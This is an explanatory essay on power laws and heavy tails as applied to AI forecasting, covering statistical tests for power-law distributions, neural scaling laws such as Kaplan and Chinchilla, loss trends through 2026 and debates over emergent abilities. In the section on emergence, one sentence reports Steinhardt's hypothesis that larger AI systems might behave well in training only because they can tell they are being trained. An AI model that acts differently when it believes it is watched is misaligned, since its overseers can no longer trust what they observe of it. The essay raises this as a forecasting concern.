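# Power laws and heavy tails in reasoning about AI progress and impact

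## What a power law is and how to establish one

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If y is proportional to x^(-2), doubling x divides y by four, whether x started at 3 or at 3 million. Taking logarithms turns y = Cx^(-a) into log y = log C − a log x, so a power law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the slope of the line is the power. Scientists have reported power laws for city populations, earthquakes, word frequencies and many other things. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people use them to forecast how models improve with more computing power, and to argue about catastrophes, runaway growth and where effort does the most good.

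### Functions and distributions

"Power law" can refer to a function or a distribution, and the two are easy to confuse. A power-law function links two measured quantities, as Newton's law of gravity links force to distance. A power-law distribution describes how often each size occurs, such as how many cities have more than a million people and how many have more than ten million. The physicist Newman's review of these distributions, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, sets Newton's law aside in a footnote because it is a function, not a distribution.

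The best-known power law in AI is a function called a neural scaling law, a fitted formula that typically gives a language model's pretraining loss from the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and makes its predictions using parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Its loss is its average error at this task on text it has not seen, measured as the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train or run the model. In a later reinforcement learning stage, developers reward the model for good answers or completed tasks.

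A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more likely than they would be under an exponential distribution or a bell curve. A formula relating loss to compute has no tail, so the fact that loss falls as a power of compute is not, on its own, a reason to think that AI accidents or AI profits follow a heavy-tailed distribution. The exponents also mean different things, since a small exponent in a scaling law means slow improvement, but in a distribution it makes extreme values more likely.

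A power-law function can turn a random quantity into one with a power-law tail. Newman shows that this happens to y^(-g) if the random quantity y can land arbitrarily close to zero. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which a number U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and its reciprocal, 1/U, has an infinite mean. The chance that 1/U exceeds 1,000 is one in 1,000, and the chance that it exceeds a million is one in a million. The randomness has to come from U, because the function only stretches it.

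### Scale invariance and phase transitions

Both kinds of power law share a property called scale invariance:

f(kx) = k^(-a) f(x)

Multiplying x by any factor k changes a power law only by a constant multiplier, so the curve keeps its shape. If file sizes follow a power law and 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, then 2-megabyte files are a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. By contrast, the exponential e^(-x) falls by a factor of 2.7 when x doubles from 1 to 2, and by a factor of 22,000 when x doubles from 10 to 20. Newman also proves that only power laws keep their shape under every rescaling.

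Physicists became interested in this because of phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in a system's overall behaviour when a condition such as temperature passes a critical value. Newman's example is a very large grid in which each square is coloured at random with probability p. At low p the coloured squares form small clusters, and at high p nearly all of them join into one cluster that spans the grid. At a critical value between these, p ≈ 0.5927, the average cluster size diverges, and the only remaining length scale is the width of a single square. If the squares are then merged into bigger blocks, the large clusters keep roughly their size and shape. The distribution of cluster sizes must therefore keep its form when the unit changes, which makes it a power law.

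Power-law functions also appear at phase transitions. Near a fluid's critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as a power of the distance from the critical temperature. According to *Theories of Matter* (2010), E. A. Guggenheim fitted seven different fluids in 1945 with an exponent of 1/3, where the simple "mean field" theory gave 1/2. Magnets of a certain type lose their magnetisation with the same exponent, about 0.33, as *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) recounts. Physicists call this sharing of exponents universality. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* explains that a real fluid has the same critical exponents as the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet made of up-or-down arrows on a grid. The exponents match because they depend on a few general features, such as short-range forces, and not on the fluid's chemistry.

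Here a shared exponent did reflect shared mathematics, and people extended the inference well beyond physics. Physics World's *pondering the power law* gives the reasoning that if earthquakes and measles outbreaks share a power law, something similar must drive both. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) quotes a description of the attitude in physics as a "power law religion".

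A power law doesn't imply that a system is at a critical point. Physical systems show critical power laws when something tunes them precisely to that point, and *Complex Systems* (2011) points out that natural systems normally aren't tuned this way. Some models do drive themselves there, which physicists call self-organised criticality. Newman thinks most observed power laws probably have nothing to do with phase transitions, and describes several more ordinary mechanisms that produce them. One is rich-get-richer growth, in which, for instance, a paper gains citations in proportion to those it already has. Another is a random walk, where the time until the walker first returns to its starting point follows a power law.

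Universality makes the underlying mechanism harder to identify, because if most details don't affect the outcome, a theory with the wrong details can still match the observations. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, calls this a curse of universality and gives the example of water. Physicists can reproduce its phase diagram, sometimes in impressive detail, by pretending that its molecules are rigid bodies carrying point charges.

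### The tail index

For a distribution, the standard form of a power law is

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(-a), for x ≥ x_min

where x_min is the size above which the law holds and a is the tail index. At a = 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as likely; at a = 2, a hundredth. (Many sources quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is a + 1.)

The mean is a·x_min/(a − 1), which grows without limit as a falls to 1. The mean is infinite when a ≤ 1, and the variance is infinite when a ≤ 2. Any actual data set has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, this average doesn't reliably predict the average of the next data set, because occasionally a single huge value outweighs all the earlier ones. The largest of n observations typically grows as n^(1/a), so with a = 0.5, collecting ten times as much data makes the largest value about a hundred times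 as large.

The tail index also fixes how concentrated the total is. Let p be the fraction of the population above some size x, so p = (x/x_min)^(-a). When a > 1, the share of the total that this group holds is (x/x_min)^(1−a). Eliminating x gives

share of the top fraction p = p^(1−1/a)

With a = 1.16, the exponent 1 − 1/a is about 0.138, and 0.2^0.138 ≈ 0.80: the top 20% hold about 80%. This is the familiar 80-20 rule, and *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes that it holds exactly only at this one value. Other values give quite different pictures:

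| Tail index a | Mean | Variance | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | finite | 34% | 5% |
| 2 | finite | infinite | 45% | 10% |
| 1.5 | finite | infinite | 58% | 22% |
| 1.16 | finite | infinite | 80% | 53% |
| 1 or below | infinite | infinite | tends to 100% | tends to 100% |

An argument that "a few interventions do most of the good" therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure well.

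### Testing a claimed distribution

The traditional method is to plot the data on logarithmic axes, look for a straight line and read off its slope. A straight line is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a lognormal (a distribution of values whose logarithms follow a bell curve), and all three plots looked roughly straight. The fitted slope can also be wrong. Newman generated a million numbers with a true tail index of 1.5, and a straight-line fit to their logarithmic histogram gave 1.26 ± 0.02. By the formula above, that error would raise the estimated share of the top 20% from 58% to 72%.

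The power law and the lognormal from that demonstration look alike, but extrapolating from the wrong one can produce large errors. The probabilities they give for an event above x_min exceeding a given size stay within a factor of three of each other out to 1,000 times x_min. At 100,000 times x_min, they differ by a factor of about 2,000.

Clauset and colleagues put together a procedure that has become the standard one:

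1. Choose x_min. For each candidate value, fit a power law to the data above it and measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the real one (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Keep the candidate with the smallest gap. Too low a value lets in data that don't follow the law, and too high a value throws good data away.
2. Estimate the tail index by maximum likelihood, that is, find the value that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous data this gives a = n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min), with a standard error of about a/√n, where n counts only the observations above x_min. On Newman's million numbers the formula returned 1.500 ± 0.002.
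3. Test the fit by simulation. Generate a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted law, refit each one from scratch, x_min included, and record its gap. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets that fit worse than the real data. At 0.1 or below, reject the power law.
4. Compare it with rivals, above all the lognormal. Compute how probable the data are under each distribution, take the logarithm of the ratio, and check whether it lies far enough from zero to rule out chance.

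Passing step 3 is weak evidence of a power law without step 4, because even the exponential and lognormal samples in the demonstration passed as power laws when they had 100 observations or fewer.

Clauset and colleagues then applied the procedure to 24 well-known examples. They could firmly reject the power law for seven, including wealth, wildfires and web links. They could not reject it for the other 17, but for most of those, other distributions were also plausible. City sizes, wars, terrorist attacks and citations, for example, could plausibly follow either a power law or a lognormal. They found only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* truly convincing, and even there a direct statistical comparison could not decide between the power law and the lognormal.

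The test can also reject data that do follow a power law. It assumes that observations are independent, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes a time series constructed to follow a power law exactly that still fails because each value depends on earlier ones. In simulations for *Beyond the Power Law* (2023), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected around 40% of samples drawn from a power law, while a related measure, the Watson test, kept false rejections under control. These problems do not make the straight-line method reliable, but they do make both passing and failing the test provisional results. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), who use the procedure to study insurance losses in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, are therefore right to call a power law "plausible".

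### The demand for a mechanism

Even if a power law survives all four steps, Michael Stumpf of Imperial College London and Mason Porter of the University of Oxford would still want to know what produces it. In a critique in *Science* that Physics World reported on, they ask for both statistical support and a worked-out mechanism, and find that most reported power laws lack both. As a rule of thumb, they consider a candidate only if it forms a roughly straight line over at least two orders of magnitude on each axis.

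Stumpf and Porter argue that power laws can arise for mundane reasons. The sum of many independent quantities with sufficiently heavy tails tends towards a power-law tail, whatever the quantities represent, much as sums of quantities with lighter tails tend towards a bell curve. Finding a power law may therefore reveal very little about the system. They also think it matters far more to know whether a distribution has a heavy tail than whether it is exactly a power law. That seems right for someone who only wants to know if huge events deserve attention. The exact form matters more to someone who needs the probability of those events, because the candidate distributions diverge quickly far out in the tail.

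The example they rate highest is the function describing how metabolic rate rises with body size. Biologists have a theory for why it should be a power law, and measurements of organisms from bacteria to whales support it.

### Testing a power-law function

*Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) notes that the four-step procedure is made for distributions. It doesn't carry over to loss against compute, because each training run yields one pair of numbers and the experimenters chose the compute themselves, so how often each amount of compute occurs only reflects their choices. They can instead fit a curve and test whether it predicts the loss of new runs.

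The curve needs a floor. Text is never wholly predictable, so loss approaches some irreducible level E however large the model and its training data, and the usual form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-b)

where C is compute and b the scaling exponent. Only the part above the floor follows a power law. On logarithmic axes the whole curve bends, but so gently that a short stretch of it looks straight. Take an invented case with E = 1.5, A = 1.5 and b = 0.1, and measure compute in multiples of the smallest run. Loss is 3.00 at C = 1, 2.69 at C = 10 and 2.45 at C = 100. A pure power law through the first and last points misses the middle one by less than 1%, which would pass for an excellent fit. Extended to C = 100 million, it gives a loss of 1.33, below the floor and so impossible. The true value is 1.74.

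The better check is therefore to hold the largest runs out of the fit, predict their loss in advance and compare the predictions with the results. This check is more informative when the held-out runs are far beyond the fitted ones. In the invented case, a held-out run at C = 1,000 would be only 2% above the straight-line prediction, a gap that ordinary variation between runs could hide, while a run at C = 1 million would be 15% above it. A successful prediction one order of magnitude out is decent support for forecasts of about that reach, but much weaker support for a forecast five orders of magnitude out.

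## Fitting a scaling law and extrapolating loss

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of data beforehand. Scaling laws let it make that choice using small models. It trains a range of them, chooses a formula for how loss depends on size, data or compute, fits it to the results, and extrapolates to the planned run. After the run, it can compare the predicted loss with the actual loss.

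### The early laws

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu carried out an early large study of this kind, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of a data set, and in all four areas error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the task. Better model designs reduced error at every data size but did not seem to increase the exponent.

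Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for model size and compute as well as data. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They fitted a pure power law, with no floor, to each resource in turn while the others were plentiful:

| What grows | Scaling exponent | Fall in loss for ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
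| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, split in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

With an exponent as small as 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^(-0.05) ≈ 0.89, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Each further 11% cut in loss takes another tenfold increase in compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In their fit, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice the data. Developers of large models roughly followed this advice for the next two years. DeepMind, for example, trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens.

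### Chinchilla and its refit

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) came to a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so at a fixed compute budget a larger N means a smaller D.

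They estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed the compute and varied the size, which gave a U-shaped loss curve with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the final losses and solved for the minimum. All three methods suggested that parameters and data should grow at roughly equal rates, and the first two gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, even though the test extrapolated to about 200 times the largest compute budget in the fixed-compute experiments.

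The formula's original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. Predictions made with the original constants differed from the recovered losses by 0.05 on average, several times the error that reading colours off a chart could introduce. The refit gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants had implied about 70, which contradicted the other two methods and the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla.

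The original error bars also looked too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would require about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500, and their own interval was some fifty times wider. Hoffmann's team later traced the problem to its optimiser, which had stopped before reaching the best fit.

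The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and then to a model with 32 times the parameters and 32 times the tokens, which takes about a thousand times the compute:

| | Original | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A, α | 406.4, 0.34 | 514.0, 0.35 |
| B, β | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,115.2, 0.37 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss at a thousand times the compute | 1.78 | 1.86 |

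The original constants and the refit forecast losses for Chinchilla that are within 2% of each other. At a thousand times the compute, the original constants give a loss below 1.82, which is the lowest loss possible under the refit at any scale, so at most one of the two fits can be right.

The advice on how to spend the compute diverges more. At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to data must leave the loss unchanged, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with compute proportional to ND gives

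D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β))

With the original exponents, the best ratio of tokens to parameters scales as compute to the power 0.06/0.62 ≈ 0.097, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the ratio by 1.95. With the refit, the power is −0.02/0.72 ≈ −0.028, and the same rise in compute lowers the ratio by about a sixth. The ratio goes from 70 tokens per parameter to roughly 137 with the original exponents, and from 20 to roughly 17 with the refit.

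Even the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP and above. The data constrain its constant B so loosely that when Besiroglu and colleagues put back five outlying runs, the estimate rose to about 12,500, with a standard error of about 61,600.

"Optimal" here also means only the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users has reason to train it for much longer than the rule implies. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to 100 times for leading models.

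### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

If compute rises a thousandfold, the optimal model size grows about 155-fold with Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and 32-fold with Chinchilla's 0.5. The exponents differ mostly because of how Kaplan's team treated its smallest models.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute the difference between the two results to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Embeddings make up most of the parameters in a very small model but few in a large one, so leaving them out lowers the count proportionally more for small models and makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using Kaplan's counting rule and range of model sizes, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

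Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the experiments and removed the differences one at a time. They counted the computation in the model's last layer, shortened a warm-up period that took up too much of the small models' training, and tuned the optimiser separately at each size. With these three changes, their results agreed with Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the learning-rate decay schedule, but Porian and colleagues found that it mattered little.

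All these choices distort small runs more than large ones, which tilts the fitted line and leads to large errors when it is extrapolated. Outsiders often can't check for this tilt, because many papers don't share their analysis code. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that only 19 did.

The compute exponents also differ, but the floor explains much of this gap. Under the Chinchilla formula, the part of loss above the floor falls with compute with an exponent of αβ/(α+β), which is 0.15 with the original constants and 0.18 with the refit, compared with Kaplan's 0.05. If loss is 2.5 and the floor is 1.8, only 28% of the loss can fall, so an exponent of 0.17 above the floor looks like 0.17 × 0.28 ≈ 0.05 for the loss as a whole. The figure of a million times the compute to halve the loss therefore holds only while loss is far above the floor,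 since a loss of 2.5 can never halve if the floor is 1.8.

### Where the exponents come from

A forecaster would have more reason to trust an exponent if a theory explained it. Many researchers think that scaling laws inherit their exponents from power laws in the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turn this into a numerical prediction from two properties of text:

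- The next token is easier to predict from a longer context. The uncertainty that remains after seeing n earlier tokens approaches its floor as n^(-γ).
- Tokens further apart are less correlated. The correlation at distance n falls as n^(-ρ).

In a sample of P tokens, chance fluctuations in correlations are about P^(-1/2). A model can learn from the correlation between tokens n apart, which shrinks as n^(-ρ), only if it is larger than these fluctuations. This limits the model to distances up to about P^(1/(2ρ)). With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty above the floor shrinks as n^(-γ), so loss above the floor falls as P^(-γ/(2ρ)).

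The team measured γ as about 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written short stories, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents matched those of small models trained on each dataset. Counting word sequences directly was infeasible, so the team estimated γ from trained models' predictions, but three model designs gave consistent values on TinyStories. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within its usable distance, which the team expects to be false for shallow networks.

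*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) proposes a mechanism that doesn't require a power law in the data. It relies on the softmax, a function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The softmax gives one option a probability near 1 only when the scores are large. Once the scores have a large typical size s, the remaining errors come from inputs where the top two options nearly tie, and loss falls as 1/s. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which shrinks as 1/s², so s grows as the cube root of training time and loss falls as time to the power −1/3.

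In Pythia, a family of openly released language models, Liu and colleagues found that loss fell with training time with exponents close to one third. The scores grew at the matching rate in some attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, but not in the final layer. If the model-size term has a similar exponent, and size and training time each grow as the square root of compute, the exponent for compute is about one sixth. Both Chinchilla fits, at 0.15 and 0.18, are near that value.

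This agreement is suggestive, but several mechanisms can produce the same exponent, as with universality in physics. Hestness and colleagues' results fit the data theory better, because their exponents differed between tasks but hardly changed with model design. The theories also describe different conditions. Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited only by the amount of data, while Liu and colleagues study how loss falls during a single pass through the data.

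To compare the two theories fairly, researchers could train one model design on several bodies of text with different values of γ and ρ, in conditions where both theories make a prediction. The data theory predicts a different exponent for each text, while the softmax theory predicts one third every time. Researchers could also keep the text fixed and replace the softmax. Developers might be able to steepen the curve by choosing better data if the exponent comes from the data, but they would have to change the model or how they train it if the exponent comes from the softmax.

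### Changes of slope

Neither theory guarantees that one exponent holds at every scale. Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted many scaling curves with a formula that lets the slope change. With a single break it is

L(x) = E + A·x^(-c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁f)

where x is compute, data or model size. Well below d the exponent is c₀, and well above it c₀ + c₁, while f sets how gradual the change is. The formula has six constants where the simple law has three, so it will usually fit better, and a better fit to past runs is not enough to show that a break is real.

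A gradual break affects runs on both sides of d, so a forecaster may detect it before reaching d, but a sharp break beyond the largest run doesn't show up in the data. Suppose the exponent dropped from 0.17 to 0.10 just past the last fitted run. At a thousand times the scale of that run, the loss above the floor would be about 60% higher than the forecast.

Slopes also change within a single training run. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that improvement slows abruptly early in training, so the loss curve looks like two straight lines on logarithmic axes. Anyone extending the first line would forecast too low a loss. In larger models, the slowdown comes at a lower loss and improvement afterwards is faster.

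The best public evidence against a sharp break over a long range comes from GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fit predicted the model's final loss very closely. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, so it was a real test across four orders of magnitude. But this is one success that OpenAI chose to publish, and companies have less reason to publish failed forecasts.

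### Has the trend continued?

A scaling law describes loss. The scaling hypothesis, which the writer Gwern Branwen set out in a 2020 essay, is the bolder claim that enlarging fairly simple neural networks and giving them more data and compute is enough to produce increasingly general intelligence. Two news reports in November 2024 cast doubt on it. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from.

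Such reports rarely made clear whether loss was higher than forecast, or whether it fell as forecast but the model was less useful than people had hoped. Only a higher loss than forecast would count against a scaling law. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. In an interview quoted in *GPT 4.5*, one of the model's developers calls predictable test loss a defining feature of the GPT approach, which suggests that its loss was not higher than forecast.

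In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published much better evidence, the company's own loss figures, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out portion of OpenAI's codebase. Private code is a good choice because the models can't have seen it online. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8.

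Two days later the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The gentle early slope of 0.022 a year includes a drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which equals more than three years of decline at that rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a much later model. OpenAI had therefore reached a lower loss in early 2025 and then released models with a higher one.

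That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum user gw, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the fast slope partly reflects catching up and shouldn't last. METR's two slopes average out to a fall of 0.04 to 0.05 a year since 2022, and that average would then be a better guide than either slope alone.

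Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. The blog doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the held-out data set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so without a correction the change could hide some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a break in 2026. A more serious possibility is a larger share of code in the training data, which would lower loss on a codebase more than on other text.

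Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as proof that pretraining still improves, and on that they are convincing. Anthropic has since published a loss curve that also falls over time, in a post by its chief science officer, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws: Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Neither series tests a scaling law, because both plot loss against dates and the law concerns compute. If L = E + A·C^(-b), then

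rate of fall in L = b × (L − E) × growth rate of C

where the growth rate is the proportional one. Loss can fall seven times as fast with no change in b, simply because compute starts growing seven times as fast. It can also stand still for two years if a company stops scaling up. Release dates are a poor substitute for compute: Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that the later model very likely used less.

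A trend over time also includes efficiency gains, which lower A without extra compute. Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on simple benchmarks. Better data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better model designs as much as using 3.7 times. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, so these multipliers may not apply to frontier models.

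Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would show whether the 2026 models lie on the earlier models' curve or below it. A stricter test would also need the loss that OpenAI forecast for each model before training it.

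## Predicting abilities from loss and compute

Most people want to know what a model will be able to do, but they can't read that directly from a forecast of its loss. One reason to doubt that they ever could comes from physics. In the 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that the laws governing a system's parts aren't enough to work out how a very large number of them will behave together. New kinds of order appear at larger scales, and scientists need new concepts to describe them. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by its pressure and flow, without tracking individual molecules.

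Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, applied this idea to AI in a 2022 series of blog posts, "More Is Different for AI". One of his examples was uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only when enough is packed together. He argued that larger AI systems might also fail in qualitatively new ways, for instance by behaving well in training only because they could tell they were being trained. He therefore wanted forecasters to use thought experiments as well as trend lines. The analogy makes new failures plausible, but it doesn't show which ones to expect or at what scale.

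### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for such changes in language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In their examples, scores stay close to random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rise well above it:

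- GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10^23.
- On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing. Models with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.
- Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only from about 10^23 FLOP.

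A flat curve can also mislead. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, without a major change in design.

The threshold for a given ability can change. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds, and LLaMA-13B later beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters.

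### The mirage argument

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues argued in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" that the jumps come from how researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance for one token raised to the tenth power:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
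|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The model improves all the way down the table, but a researcher who records only whole answers sees almost nothing happen at first.

Schaeffer's team tested this in three ways. First, they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the jumps became smooth curves. With larger test sets, they found that the small models got a few answers entirely right. Next, they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. Finally, they made image-processing networks appear to jump in ability by choosing similarly strict measures, such as counting a success only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

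The argument explains why early progress can be invisible, but not why the later rise is so steep. If loss per token on a task falls as A·C^(-b), the chance of getting all k tokens right is

exp(−kA·C^(-b))

A longer answer delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis, because k only multiplies A. Going from 1% to 90% requires the loss to fall 44-fold, which takes 44 times the compute if b = 1 and about 1,900 times if b = 0.5. If b = 0.17, which is typical of loss on general text, it would take billions of times the compute.

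Performance on some tasks, such as three-digit addition, can improve steeply with scale. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Under the formula above, with parameters in place of compute, these scores imply an exponent of about 0.8 between the first two models and 0.9 between the last two. That is fairly consistent with a single power law, so the change may well have been smooth. But the exponent for loss on general text was 0.076 in OpenAI's 2020 fit, and about 0.35 for loss above the floor in the Chinchilla fits. A forecast based only on overall loss would therefore have predicted much slower improvement in addition.

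Wei and colleagues had made part of the mirage argument themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. They pointed out that this did not let them predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. On each of 12 tests, models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Loss is therefore a better predictor of ability than parameter count or compute, at least for models that share a design, a training corpus and a way of splitting text into tokens.

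Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were two sets of exams and two sets of mathematics problems, and on these models did no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2. Du's team rescored the exams with continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This probability also stayed flat until about the same loss, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the threshold. The 2.2 figure applies only to their text and tokens, so it can't be used to judge a model with a loss of 0.9 on OpenAI's code.

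Some jumps may also disappear when researchers average over models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which some training runs acquire an ability and others don't, even though they differ only in their random starting point. If the proportion that acquire it rises with scale, the average score climbs gradually even though no individual model improves gradually.

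Krakauer and colleagues object to calling any of this emergence. In complex-systems science, a system has emergent properties when a simpler, higher-level description is enough to predict its behaviour, as fluid dynamics is for water. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt. To show that an ability is emergent, researchers would have to find a new, compressed organisation inside the network that accounts for it, and a graph of test scores can't show that. This definition is closer to Anderson's, but the distinction matters little to someone who only needs to know when a model will gain an ability.

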